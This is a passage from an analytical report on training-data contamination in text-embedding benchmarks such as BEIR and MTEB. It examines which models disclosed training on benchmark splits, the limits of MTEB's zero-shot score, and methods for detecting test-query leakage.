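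BGE-en-icl, another model built on Mistral-7B, had a still longer list of datasets in the larger of its two training mixes. *BitNet Text Embeddings* (2026) follows this list in training a family of low-precision models. The list includes the same five BEIR datasets plus ArguAna and FiQA, for a total of seven of the original 15. It also has training data for classification, clustering and sentence similarity, much of it under the names of MTEB tasks. BEIR's release has no training pairs for ArguAna, and the list does not specify which portion of that dataset the developers used.

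In *Gemini Embedding*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that E5-mistral, BGE-en-icl, SFR-Mistral and Nvidia's NV-Embed relied on large amounts of in-domain training data and overfitted to particular benchmarks as a result. Lee and colleagues work for Google, which sells a rival model, and they cite *MMTEB* for this claim instead of testing it themselves.

### Shorter lists in 2025

Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding models, released in June 2025, took the lead on several MTEB leaderboards, but their developers described the training data much more vaguely. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) describes the fine-tuning data in one row of a table, which names 12 datasets, including MS MARCO, NQ and HotpotQA, and ends in "etc". The labelled data came to about seven million pairs, and another 12 million were synthetic. Readers can't tell from this whether the developers also used FEVER or FiQA.

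The omission matters most for the second English version of MTEB, where the largest Qwen3 model averaged 69.4 on retrieval and Gemini Embedding averaged 64.4. That version does not include MS MARCO or NQ, so Zhang and colleagues name training data for only one of its ten retrieval tasks, HotpotQA. If "etc" covers FEVER and FiQA, their list includes training data for three of the ten.

The training list also includes DuReader, T2Ranking and Multi-CPR, Chinese collections that supply retrieval tests to C-MTEB, the Chinese counterpart of MTEB, on which the models scored well. Another dataset on the list, MLDR, is a multilingual collection of long documents and one of the tests the paper uses to compare rerankers. Zhang and colleagues call their evaluation "comprehensive and fair" and do not label any result as in-domain or zero-shot.

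Google took a different approach with Gemini Embedding, released three months earlier. Lee and colleagues left out many MTEB datasets because training on them "improved the performance only on their own test split". They attribute this mainly to leakage between training and test data or to dataset biases. Developers rarely state so plainly that a benchmark's training data brought no wider benefit. This group had reason to check because it chose its training mixture through a fine-grained search over many combinations.

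Even so, the paper does not settle whether Gemini Embedding's scores are zero-shot. Lee and colleagues do not name the "many" datasets they dropped, and those they kept include an unspecified subset of the academic datasets behind Gecko, an earlier Google model that also had a zero-shot variant. The paper also does not quantify the gains that failed to carry over. Gemini Embedding may have had less exposure than Qwen3-Embedding, but the two papers do not give enough detail to confirm this or to work out how much of the five-point gap between the models comes from training data.

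Fuller disclosure was possible at the time. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025), published in the same month as the Qwen3 paper, lists its pretraining datasets separately from those used for fine-tuning and distillation. Separate lists help because labelled fine-tuning data can teach a model what counts as relevant in a particular dataset, while pretraining data mainly familiarises it with the documents.

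### Benchmark data in the models of 2026

By 2026, some researchers were treating BEIR's training splits as a ready-made training collection. *Influence Guided Sampling for Domain Adaptation of Text Retrievers* (2026), which is about fitting retrievers to particular subjects, lists seven of them:

| BEIR training split | Entries | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 499,184 | 62.2% |
| FEVER | 109,810 | 13.7% |
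| NQ | 100,231 | 12.5% |
| HotpotQA | 85,000 | 10.6% |
| FiQA | 5,500 | 0.7% |
| NFCorpus | 2,590 | 0.3% |
| SciFact | 809 | 0.1% |

The paper's heading describes these as relevance judgments, but the figures for FiQA and SciFact match the numbers of training queries that Ren and colleagues counted. Because the datasets differ so much in size, their names alone give little idea of how much data a developer used. A developer who lists MS MARCO and SciFact may have used 600 times as much data from MS MARCO as from SciFact.

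The same paper lists development data for five datasets, including DBPedia and Quora. BEIR supplies no training pairs for those two, so a developer could train on their development splits and truthfully report using no BEIR training split for either.

Benchmark material also appears in the first stage of training, which developers often call unsupervised. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) describes first-stage data in 2,452 subsets, published under a name that ends in "unsupervised". One subset is called "beir_dbpedia", but it is unclear from the name whether its queries come from the benchmark or were made from the benchmark's documents. Other subsets contain pairs from StackExchange, Quora and PAQ. PAQ is a more definite concern because it contains some of NQ's test questions. Unless someone removed these questions, a model that trains on PAQ trains on them before it reaches the labelled data.

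The term "self-supervised" can mislead in the same way. *Influence Guided Sampling for Domain Adaptation of Text Retrievers* uses it for the training objective of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model, but the model's training data included MS MARCO, NQ and Quora, which all have human labels. Someone who read only the description of the method could easily think the model was trained without labelled queries.

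An Nvidia model family led RTEB, a newer retrieval benchmark that keeps some of its test sets private, at the end of November 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) documents the family's architecture, training data and training procedures, and releases the weights. A model can therefore lead the benchmark even when its developer discloses how it was trained. A list of public training splits also matters less for the private test sets, because they have no public training split.

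### Disclosed training splits compared

The table covers models for which a paper names at least some of the retrieval training data, and some models whose data remains unknown. It lists only datasets that are also in BEIR.

| Model | Date | BEIR datasets named as training data | How the results are presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | December 2022 | MS MARCO, NQ | Two in-domain results, the rest zero-shot transfer |
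| E5-mistral | January 2024 | MS MARCO, NQ, HotpotQA, FEVER, Quora | No in-domain label, but extra scores for smaller training mixes |
| Commercial models from OpenAI, Cohere and Voyage | 2023–2024 | Unknown | Included in E5-mistral's comparison with a warning |
| Gemini Embedding | March 2025 | Unknown (an unnamed subset of academic datasets) | State of the art on MTEB |
| Qwen3-Embedding | June 2025 | MS MARCO, NQ, HotpotQA; the rest unknown | No in-domain or zero-shot label |
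| BitNet embedding models | June 2026 | MS MARCO, NQ, HotpotQA, FEVER, Quora, ArguAna, FiQA | Scores on the second English MTEB |

E5-mistral's developers may look more compromised than Alibaba's only because they disclosed more of their training datasets. Ranking models lower when their developers list more datasets would reward developers for leaving some out.

### Closed models and open weights

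Companies that sell access to embedding models often keep the training data secret. When E5-mistral's developers compared their model with commercial ones in early 2024, they found few details about how the others had been built and concluded that a fair comparison was not feasible. They printed the scores anyway and reported that E5-mistral won by "a significant margin":

| Model | BEIR average (15 datasets) |
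|---|---|
| E5-mistral, all training data | 56.9 |
| Voyage's voyage-lite-01-instruct | 55.6 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 55.4 |
| Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 | 55.0 |
| E5-mistral, synthetic data and MS MARCO only | 52.2 |

E5-mistral ranks first or last depending on which of its training mixes is used in the comparison. The top row would be the fair comparison if the commercial models had trained on the same five BEIR datasets. If they had trained on none of the five, even the bottom row would favor E5-mistral, because that version trained on MS MARCO. Without lists of the companies' training datasets, readers can't tell which row to use.

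Missing information doesn't show that a closed model was trained on the benchmark. Its developer may well have large collections of its own, such as search logs, and little need for FiQA's 5,500 queries. But customers cannot check whether the model was trained on them. Cohere advertises state-of-the-art retrieval on financial documents for *Embed 5*, its latest embedding model. The bank in the earlier example would benefit from knowing whether such a claim rests on training on FiQA or on material closer to the bank's own archive.

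Published weights let outsiders run a model on new test sets but don't show what it was trained on. Xie (2026) makes this complaint in *OpenEmbed* about embedding models that handle images as well as text. Google, Amazon and ByteDance offer theirs only through paid interfaces, while Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia release weights, but according to Xie none of the six publishes its full fine-tuning data. The OpenEmbed release includes the code and the data, 51 million pairs from 122 datasets. Others can therefore search the data for test queries and retrain the model without a suspect dataset, which they could not do with only a list of dataset names.

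### Code and document images

Code retrieval has the same pattern. Ten of the 12 tasks in MTEB's code benchmark come from CoIR, a collection of code search tests whose datasets have their own training splits. Three of the 12 are built on CodeSearchNet, a large set of functions and their descriptions, and CodeSearchNet is on Qwen3-Embedding's training list. Zhang and colleagues report the three scores without marking them as in-domain.

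They also print scores for gte-Qwen2-7B, an earlier model from the same developers and of similar size, so it is possible to see where the new model gained most:

| Code tasks | gte-Qwen2-7B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet, MTEB version | 87.0 | 92.7 | 5.7 |
| CodeSearchNet, CoIR version | 71.8 | 89.5 | 17.7 |
| CodeSearchNet, completing a function | 66.2 | 96.4 | 30.1 |
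| Mean of the other nine tasks | 57.9 | 76.6 | 18.7 |

The three tasks gained 17.8 points on average, slightly less than the other nine, which suggests that the CodeSearchNet data was not the main reason for the improvement. The new model may be better at code in general, or "etc" may include training splits for other CoIR tasks. The gains on those other tasks are very uneven. The score rose from 57.7 to 93.7 on a test made from multi-turn programming conversations, but only from 32.2 to 32.8 on one that involves translating deep-learning code. Exposure to only some of the datasets could produce this pattern, but so could differences in task difficulty.

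Leaving out the synthetic data when training the smallest Qwen3 model lowered its average on the second English MTEB by 5.1 points, from 70.7 to 65.6, but its average on the code benchmark by only 0.8. Its code performance therefore depended almost entirely on the labelled data. That would be expected if the labelled data closely resembled the tests, although the synthetic data may also have contained little code.

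Document-image retrieval, in which a model searches pictures of pages instead of extracted text, began under similar conditions. The first version of ViDoRe, its best-known benchmark, took some of its tests from existing question-answering datasets with public training splits, such as DocVQA and InfoVQA. A developer can therefore train on one part of DocVQA and report an in-domain ViDoRe score on another part.

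The field has since moved to newer versions, and Oldridge and Xie both report results on the third version of ViDoRe. A new test set removes the direct link to the old training splits, though a model may still benefit from having trained on similar kinds of pages. Outsiders can look for such similarities in OpenEmbed's released data, but not in the data behind the Google, Amazon and Voyage models that it outscored on the third version.

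### From a list of datasets to the size of a gain

Even a complete list leaves open how much the exposure was worth. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* gives enough results to show why:

| E5-mistral's training data | Average on MTEB's 15 retrieval datasets |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 46.9 |
| Synthetic data and MS MARCO | 52.2 |
| MS MARCO only | 54.4 |
| Synthetic data and all 13 public datasets | 56.9 |

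Adding the other 12 public datasets to the synthetic data and MS MARCO raised the average score across the 15 test datasets by 4.7 points. Four of those 12 (NQ, HotpotQA, FEVER and Quora) have test sets in that average. The whole gain could have come from these four, which would then have risen by nearly 18 points on average, or more varied training data could have made the model better at search in general, raising all 15 by 4.7 points each. The list of training data is the same either way, so readers can't use it to tell where the gain came from.

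The gain also depends on the baseline. The model trained on MS MARCO alone did better on retrieval than the one that also used synthetic data, and the full mix scored only 2.5 points higher than the MS MARCO model. Neither figure isolates the effect of exposure, because the full mix also added datasets such as SQuAD and TriviaQA, which are not among the 15 but train similar skills.

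## How the MTEB leaderboard measures exposure

MTEB's maintainers turn each model's list of training datasets into a percentage, the zero-shot score. Chung and colleagues define it as

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of the benchmark's datasets that the model has trained on and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark. A model that has trained on none of them scores 100%. Chung and colleagues call this a coarse estimate of how in-domain a model is. One reason is that every dataset counts the same. FiQA's 5,500 training queries lower the score as much as MS MARCO's half a million, whether or not the training raised any test result.

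A footnote in Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) reverses the definition of the zero-shot score, giving it as the share of the evaluation set that the developer has reported training on. By that definition, a score of 95% would mean that the model had trained on almost the whole benchmark. The footnote is probably a mistake, because the main text says that people often recommend a model with a higher zero-shot score over one with slightly better benchmark results.

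### One model, several scores

The score depends heavily on which tasks are in the denominator. Suppose a developer trains a model on four of the 15 retrieval datasets in the original English MTEB and on nothing else in the benchmark. The score is $1 - 4/15 = 73.3\%$ over the retrieval datasets alone and $1 - 4/56 = 92.9\%$ over all 56 tasks in the benchmark. MTEB's code drops the decimals instead of rounding, so it returns 73% and 92%.

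The higher figure, 92%, is correct for the overall average. If training added eight points on each of the four datasets, the 56-task mean would rise by 0.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the retrieval mean. But someone who needs a search model will look mainly at the retrieval mean, and 92% understates the exposure there. The function that computes the score accepts any list of tasks, so anyone can calculate it for retrieval alone.

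The same problem affects Chung and colleagues' own example. They give E5-mistral a score of 95% on the second English version of MTEB, and take its strong results there as a sign that it generalizes well to unseen tasks. That version has 41 tasks, so 95% corresponds to two datasets, evidently HotpotQA and FEVER. Both are retrieval datasets:

| Tasks counted | Datasets E5-mistral trained on | Zero-shot score |
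|---|---|---|
| Original version, 15 retrieval datasets | 5 | 66% |
| Second version, 10 retrieval tasks | 2 | 80% |
| Second version, all 41 tasks | 2 | 95% |

E5-mistral may well generalize, but the 95% comes partly from tasks such as classification, where its developers had less reason to use the benchmark's training data. The rise from 66% to 80% on retrieval comes from a change in the benchmark, not in the model.

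### Where the list of training datasets comes from

Developers supply the list of a model's training datasets themselves. *Evaluation with MTEB*, a guide for users of the Sentence Transformers library for embedding models, lists training datasets among the metadata that a developer adds to MTEB before submitting results.

The metadata once had a field for benchmarks on which a model was zero-shot, and MTEB assumed that a model was not zero-shot unless this field showed otherwise. The maintainers replaced the field with the list of training datasets, which allowed them to calculate a score. According to MTEB's *Models*, the project's current documentation, the calculation has four steps:

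1. Read the model's list of training datasets. If there is no list, return no score.
2. If the developer adapted the model from another one, add that base model's list.
3. Add any tasks that MTEB has recorded as similar to the listed datasets.
4. Count how many of the benchmark's tasks are now on the list, and convert the count into a percentage.

The second step catches some inherited exposure. If a company fine-tunes a published embedding model on legal contracts and the published model's list includes FiQA, the company's model also counts as trained on FiQA. But if the published model has no list, the code adds nothing to the company's list. The company can then declare that it used none of MTEB's datasets, and its model receives 100% even if the published model had trained on FiQA. The code thus treats a base model with no list as if it had trained on nothing in the benchmark, although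 it gives no score to a model with no list of its own.

The third step depends on someone having linked the datasets. When the maintainers added the training list, one reviewer asked whether the code should reject names that don't match an MTEB task. Another replied that this would be hard because some datasets meant only for training overlap with the tasks. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia might have seen examples from many tasks, and only extensive testing would show which. PAQ raises the same difficulty because its machine-generated questions include some of NQ's test questions. If MTEB hasn't linked the two datasets, listing PAQ doesn't lower a model's score on a benchmark that includes NQ.

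A model can score 100% and still benefit from benchmark data it wasn't directly trained on. A student model can learn from a teacher that trained on FEVER, and its developer can truthfully leave FEVER off the list of training datasets. Developers can also use the public test sets to choose between versions of a model. stephantul points out in *Evaluating static models on RTEB* that MTEB's open data makes it feasible to climb the leaderboard this way without training directly on the data.

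The leaderboard's retrieval results are much easier to check than its zero-shot scores. Chung and colleagues describe a system in which each result records the versions of the model, dataset and software, so others can rerun the test. For a closed model, this works only if the company still serves the same version. Rerunning the test does not reveal what the model was trained on, so reviewers have to rely on the developer's statement or look for other evidence.

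### The second English version

The most direct way to raise every model's zero-shot score is to remove the datasets that developers train on. MTEB's maintainers did some of this in the second English version, written MTEB(eng, v2). (MTEB v2, which Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025) announces, is a release of the evaluation software and not this benchmark.)

*MMTEB* describes how the maintainers cut the original 56 tasks to 41. Besides excluding MS MARCO and NQ, they aimed to remove tasks that added little information. To find these, they used linear regression to predict models' scores on each task from their scores on the others. They removed the most predictable task and repeated the process until the predicted and actual scores for the most predictable remaining task had a rank correlation below 0.9. They kept a task if the predicted scores were too far off or if removing it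 would have eliminated an entire task type.

The maintainers also shrank the large retrieval collections. For each query, they combined the results of several retrievers and kept the top 250 documents, and they used at most 1,000 queries per dataset. This cut the largest collections from over five million documents to at most 250,000, so the benchmark took much less compute to run. It did not address exposure, because a model trained on HotpotQA still has an advantage on a smaller version of HotpotQA.

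Model rankings on the two versions are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The maintainers designed the new version to match the old one with less computation, but this similarity is in tension with their other goal of a zero-shot benchmark. If training on benchmark data distorted the old ranking, a new ranking that closely matches it probably keeps some of the distortion.

Three small English models, all-MiniLM-L6, all-MiniLM-L12 and all-mpnet-base, did noticeably worse on the new version. *MMTEB* suggests that this is because they were trained on MS MARCO and NQ. That is plausible, but E5-mistral was trained on both as well, so excluding those datasets doesn't by itself explain why the small models stood out. They may have depended more on familiar data, or the remaining tasks may suit larger models better. These explanations are hard to separate because the maintainers changed the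 task selection and the collection sizes at the same time.

### Average performance and the zero-shot score

Chung and colleagues plot models' mean performance on the original English MTEB against their zero-shot scores. In the caption, they attribute the results of the highest-ranking models to training on benchmark tasks and add that models with lower results might do better on unfamiliar data.

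A plot like this can show that models with more exposure tend to rank higher, but it can't show that the exposure is the reason. Developers lengthened their training lists in the same years in which they moved to larger language models and began to use synthetic data, and any of these changes could have raised the scores. The E5 family, whose developers published results for several training mixes, shows how misleading the comparison can be:

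| Model | Datasets trained on, of the 15 | Zero-shot score on the 15 | Retrieval average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, middle size | 2 | 86% | 48.7 |
| E5-mistral, MS MARCO only | 1 | 93% | 54.4 |
| E5-mistral, full training mix | 5 | 66% | 56.9 |

From the first of these models to the last, the zero-shot score falls by 20 percentage points and the retrieval score rises by 8.2 points. Those two models alone would not show how much of the rise is due to exposure, but the middle model scores 5.7 points higher than the first in retrieval despite having trained on fewer of the benchmark's datasets. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than exposure, probably the larger language model underneath. Even the remaining 2.5 points may come partly from the greater variety of the full mix.

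Models with unknown training data have no zero-shot score, so they can't be placed on such a plot. Many are commercial models with high benchmark results. Including them would weaken the apparent relationship between exposure and performance if they trained on little of the benchmark, and strengthen it if they trained on much of it.

### The dispute over hiding exposed models

The maintainers first used the training lists to decide which models the leaderboard should show. This filter began as *Zero shot* (2025), a code change that project member x-tabdeveloping proposed on GitHub. The discussion was mostly about models with unknown training data. After talking to Kenneth Enevoldsen, another maintainer, x-tabdeveloping planned to keep these models visible with a warning sign.

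Orion Weller, an *MMTEB* co-author, strongly objected, arguing that showing these models at all would keep rewarding companies for hiding their data. Because so many companies cared about the leaderboard, Weller saw a strict default as a chance to change how they trained their models.

Enevoldsen worried that a strict filter would leave most benchmarks too empty, and that visitors who couldn't find OpenAI's models would switch it off or go to another leaderboard, where MTEB's maintainers would have no influence. Enevoldsen also said they would happily recommend a model from OpenAI or Cohere to a friend even though its training data is unknown, but probably not a model that had trained on the benchmark's training splits. This preference makes sense if the commercial models have not trained on the same splits, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they have.

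Weller suggested a compromise: companies could certify that they had not trained on the benchmark, without revealing what they had trained on. Enevoldsen thought this would be easier for companies than publishing a list of training datasets. A company could state which tasks its model was zero-shot on, although readers would then guess that it had trained on the rest.

Enevoldsen merged the change on January 8, 2025, with the more lenient filter as the default. The table shows how three policies would treat the same model on the second English version, depending on what its developer declares:

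| Developer's declaration | Filter adopted in January 2025 | Strict filter | Percentage display |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on any of the 41 tasks | Visible | Visible | 100% |
| FEVER's training split | Hidden | Hidden | 97% |
| No list of training data | Visible with a warning | Hidden | No percentage |

Under the adopted filter, a developer who had trained on FEVER could make a hidden model visible again by withdrawing the list of training data. Chung and colleagues report that leaderboard users complained that the filter penalized transparency, because it hid strong models whose developers had disclosed their training data. The maintainers accepted the criticism and replaced the filter with a more granular approach that gives the percentage as context for each model's results.

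A percentage reduces the penalty for disclosing training data, since a model with one declared dataset now loses a few points on a secondary figure and keeps its place in the table. Developers still have an incentive to withhold the list. A developer whose model would get 66% on retrieval may prefer to have no percentage, and whether that helps depends on how suspicious readers are of a missing figure.

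When users search MTEB's software for models that are zero-shot on a chosen set of tasks, it still applies the strict rule and leaves out every model with no training list. Users can therefore follow Weller's policy when choosing a model, even though the leaderboard did not adopt it as the default.

### Reporting contamination

MTEB's *Running the Leaderboard* asks anyone who finds contamination in a model's training data to open an issue on GitHub or, preferably, submit a change that adds the dataset to the model's list of training datasets. The model's zero-shot score falls once the maintainers accept the change. The procedure works best for models whose developers have published their data or described it in a paper, because outsiders can then point to evidence.

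The list no longer shows which splits of a dataset a model trained on. When the maintainers introduced it, each entry named a dataset and the splits used, so a model trained on ArguAna's test split would be listed with "ArguAna" and "test". Chung and colleagues still described this format in June 2025. In the current documentation, an entry gives only the dataset's name, and the example used is the ArguAna test set.

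A model that trained on FiQA's test queries and one that trained only on FiQA's training split would therefore have the same entry and lose the same amount from their scores, although only the first model's FiQA result is invalid. Enevoldsen had pointed out in January 2025 that the proposed categories had no place for a model trained on the test set. One of Enevoldsen's suggestions, separate symbols for training-split exposure, test leakage and unknown data, would have given readers more information than a single percentage does.

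Most entries probably refer to training splits. Hugging Face notes that the score typically covers only those splits. This is to be expected, since developers write the lists and few would knowingly train on test data and then declare it.

### Whether training on the training splits is legitimate

Developers can justify using training splits because dataset makers publish them for training, and leaving them out gives up human-labelled examples that may improve the model. HotpotQA, for example, is useful for training a model to answer questions that need several documents. Most customers want the best model available and have no reason to care whether it was zero-shot on an academic benchmark. MTEB also accepts models trained on these splits.

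This is a good defense of the training, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting scores are comparable. In the GitHub discussion, Luke Merrick, a developer of the embedding model Arctic Embed, was frustrated that retrieval models topped the leaderboard after training on the training sets of "nearly half the datasets in the benchmark". Nobody could tell whether they were better models or had only overfitted to the evaluation. Merrick had a competing model to promote, but also had evidence of such overfitting from tests on a less familiar dataset.

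The leaderboard mixes in-domain and zero-shot results in different proportions for different models. The disclosed training lists include between two and seven of the original 15 retrieval datasets, and some companies disclose nothing. Even if every developer has access to the same training splits, the comparison is a fair test of in-domain search only if they all use them.

The claim that customers benefit also needs evidence for each dataset. Gemini Embedding's developers found no wider benefit from training on many of MTEB's datasets. If that is typical, much of this training raises leaderboard scores but does little for someone searching a new collection. Training on HotpotQA may still have a wider benefit, but a higher HotpotQA score can't establish that.

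The strength of the objection also depends on the benchmark version. The original English MTEB was a general comparison of embedding models, whereas the maintainers intended the second version to be zero-shot. If a developer trains on FEVER and reports an average on the second version without mentioning the training, readers may mistake the result for a zero-shot one.

Merrick praised Google for also testing a "zero shot" variant of its Gecko model and publishing the results. This approach lets a developer offer customers a model trained on all useful data and give researchers a cleaner score from a second model. However, it requires another training run, which is expensive for a large model, and the cleaner score describes a model that customers may not be able to use. Researchers must also still rely on the developer's account of the training data. Merrick considered secret test data more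 reliable for a benchmark that really needs to prevent overfitting.

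## Searching training data for test material

A list of training datasets doesn't show whether the data contained any test queries. When developers release the data itself, anyone can search it for test leakage. How much a search finds depends heavily on how it compares texts, because most test queries repeated in training data differ from the originals by at least a word or two.

### Exact matches, n-grams and sentence vectors

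Researchers can use exact string matching to look for test texts that also appear in the training data. They first normalise both sets of texts, for example by converting everything to lower case and collapsing spaces. They can then compare hashes, which are short codes computed from each text, and this is fast even for a billion texts. A match on a long or unusual text is strong evidence that the training data contained it, but a single changed word prevents a match.

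N-gram overlap also catches partial copies. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words, and a common measure is the share of a test text's n-grams that also occur in the training data:

$$\text{containment} = \frac{|G(t) \cap G(D)|}{|G(t)|}$$

where $G(t)$ is the set of n-grams in the test text $t$ and $G(D)$ is the set in the training data $D$. Researchers have to choose both $n$ and the level at which they count a text as copied. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes several choices. GPT-2's developers counted shared 8-grams, while the developers of Qwen2.5-Coder deleted every training text that had a 10-gram in common with a test set. Long n-grams rarely match by chance, so they work well for documents. They don't work for short queries, since a query of fewer than 13 words contains no 13-gram at all.

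Nearest-neighbour search compares meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns every query into a vector, and the search returns the few training queries closest to each test query. People then read the pairs and decide which are requests for the same information. BM25 can also find candidates, but Zhan and colleagues found that an embedding model retrieved more similar queries.

The wedding dress query from the 2020 Deep Learning test set shows how the methods differ. The test query is "average wedding dress alteration cost". The table compares it with its duplicate in MS MARCO's training split and with an invented query that asks about something else:

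| Search method | "average cost for wedding dress alterations" (duplicate) | "average cost of a wedding dress" (different question) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Missed | No match |
| 13-grams | Missed, because the test query has only five words | No match |
| Two-word sequences | Containment 0.25, missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Containment 0.25, no match |
| Single words | Containment 0.8, found | Containment 0.8, false alarm |
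| Sentence vectors and a human check | Found | Probably a candidate, but a reader would reject it |

Counting single words finds the duplicate but gives the wrong query the same score, so only the human check distinguishes them. That check takes the most work, and it can't find a duplicate that the embedding model didn't return as a candidate.

### Repeated questions in open-domain question answering

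An exact-match search can miss much of the overlap between training and test questions. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel examined three randomly split question-answering datasets, NQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. No test question appeared word for word in its dataset's training split, so an exact-match search would have found no overlap.

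For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, the researchers collected up to 50 training questions with a similar answer, and three expert annotators looked among them for paraphrases of the test question. Two people annotated each question in a sample of 100, and they agreed 93% of the time.

| Dataset | Test questions whose answer is in the training data | Test questions with a paraphrase in the training data |
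|---|---|---|
| NQ | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% |

In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from the training question by only one or two words. A good embedding model would probably find those, but it might miss the pair about Lindisfarne, in which one question asks where two saints lived and the other mentions a monastery and a folk-rock band. Lewis and colleagues could find this pair because both questions have the same answer.

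They also split the scores by type of overlap. A question-answering system that used DPR to find passages answered 41.3% of NQ's test questions correctly. It got 69.4% of the repeated questions right, 34.6% of the new questions whose answers had occurred in training, and 19.3% of the questions with new answers. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because questions about countries and public figures are more likely to have answers that occur in training and may also be easier. The scores measure final answers, so they don't show how much DPR's rankings alone benefited.

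### What counts as a paraphrase in ELI5

ELI5, a dataset of questions and long answers from a Reddit forum, was divided using a method meant to keep similar questions in the same split. The method compared questions by their words, giving more weight to rare ones. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) found that it had missed many paraphrases.

They took 300 questions from the validation set, which served as test data, and used their own retriever to find the seven closest training questions for each. Three crowdworkers rated each pair as a paraphrase, a different question on a similar topic, or unrelated. By majority rating, 81% of the validation questions had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had at least one paraphrase or question on a similar topic. The workers earned four cents per pair, which comes to about $250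 in total if each of the three received that amount.

The 81% figure is less certain than it looks, because agreement between the raters was only fair (a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). A classifier trained on Quora's duplicate questions found paraphrases for only 46% of the same 300 questions, but Krishna and colleagues noticed that it often missed valid paraphrases with very different wording. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) compared all of ELI5's questions by the similarity of their vectors and also found substantial overlap, but less than 81%.

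*CREPE* (2022), a paper on questions with false assumptions, disputes the figure more directly. It used the same retriever to find the seven closest training questions for each of 104 validation questions, but rated the pairs on a stricter four-point scale. Only 23.1% of the validation questions had a paraphrase among the seven. Another 31.7% had a training question with a similar purpose but a different literal meaning or a different assumption. For example, one question about blood transfusions assumes that donated red blood cells carry DNA, and its closest match does not.

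The stricter scale suits question answering, because a false assumption changes what a good answer should contain, but the looser one may be more useful for retrieval, since the same document could answer both versions of the transfusion question. Krishna and colleagues' results suggest that even loose matches matter. Their retriever ranked a correct Wikipedia article first for 14.0% of the questions with a paraphrase and 5.3% of those without, although the second group had only 53 questions.

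### Familiar queries in the Deep Learning tests

Zhan and colleagues used a similar search on MS MARCO and the two Deep Learning test sets. They used BM25 and an embedding model to find ten training queries each for every test query, and three annotators judged whether any of them had the same or a similar intent:

| Test set | Duplicate intent | Similar intent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 (43 queries) | 51% | 28% | 21% |
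| Deep Learning 2020 (54 queries) | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| MS MARCO development split (sample of 100) | 34% | 19% | 47% |

The first two figures for 2019 add up to 79%, which happens to equal the percentage of 2019 test queries that shared a relevant passage with a training query, as measured separately by Zhan and colleagues. The annotators saw at most 20 candidates per test query, so the true overlap may be higher. They agreed only moderately on intent, with an average kappa of 0.54, and the distinction between "similar" and "neither" is partly subjective.

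Deleting every familiar test query would have left only about nine of the 43 from 2019. Zhan and colleagues instead proposed two ways to make new splits. For small test sets, they keep all the test queries and train one model on the training queries closest to them and another on more distant ones. They used this method to measure the losses of 11 to 14% for embedding models. For large test sets, they group all the queries into five clusters by vector similarity, train on four clusters, and test separately on queries from those four and from the fifth. They repeat this until each cluster has been left out once.

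On MS MARCO's development split, the second method changed which system looked better at finding relevant passages. For queries from clusters used in training, an embedding model placed 84.8% of the relevant passages in its first hundred results, compared with 82.4% for a reranker working on BM25's results. For queries from the cluster left out of training, the embedding model fell to 78.9% and the reranker only to 81.5%. BM25 alone, which needs no training, stayed at about 67%, so the queries from the left-out cluster were no harder for it.

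These splits separate familiar from unfamiliar queries, but both kinds still use MS MARCO's passages and labelling rules. The drop in performance on unfamiliar queries therefore measures only part of the advantage in-domain training gives. Fröbe and colleagues used a related search to choose the leaking queries for their training experiments.

### E5-mistral's search of MTEB

E5-mistral's developers checked their training data against every test set in MTEB. In an appendix to *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, they describe an exact string match that ignored upper and lower case and spacing. They sorted the matches into three groups:

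| Type of match | What they found | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Common expressions | Phrases such as "i need a coffee" | Not contamination, because they occur in many contexts |
| Test questions | Four DBPedia test questions in TriviaQA's training set | Insignificant |
| Shared documents | Wikipedia passages in DBPedia, NQ and TriviaQA | Standard practice, not contamination |

They concluded that they had found no substantial contamination that could change the paper's main findings. The four questions make up only 1% of DBPedia's 400 test queries, which supports this conclusion for exact copies.

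The search provides almost no evidence about paraphrases. E5-mistral's training mix includes NQ and TriviaQA, two of the datasets in which Lewis and colleagues found paraphrases of about a third of the test questions but no exact duplicates. BEIR uses a slightly different selection of NQ test queries, but it probably contains similar repeats.

The developers could not search the training data of their base model Mistral-7B or of GPT-4, which wrote some of the synthetic examples. They argued that comparisons remain valid if other researchers use the same models. That holds for a comparison between two embedding models built on Mistral-7B, but not for one with a small model such as E5, whose base model may have been trained on different test material.

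Exact matches can also be false alarms. *ItColBERT* (2026), which introduces an Italian retriever, compared about 54,000 training questions from an Italian version of the question-answering dataset SQuAD with 7,583 test questions. Nine matched exactly, but on inspection each was a generic question with a different answer passage in each split. Training on such a pair could even hurt the test score, because the model would learn to prefer the wrong passage.

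### LightOn's filtered test sets

The company LightOn went further and removed overlapping material from BEIR itself. In April 2026 it released two small retrievers. DenseOn is an ordinary embedding model, while LateOn is a late-interaction model, which keeps a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and compares the query's vectors with the document's. DenseOn scored 56.2 on BEIR and LateOn scored 57.2, according to LightOn's launch announcement, *The Retriever You Actually Need* (2026). In the model card *DenseOn unsupervised*, LightOn acknowledges a real risk of hidden leakage, because it had mostly used BEIR to choose its training mix.

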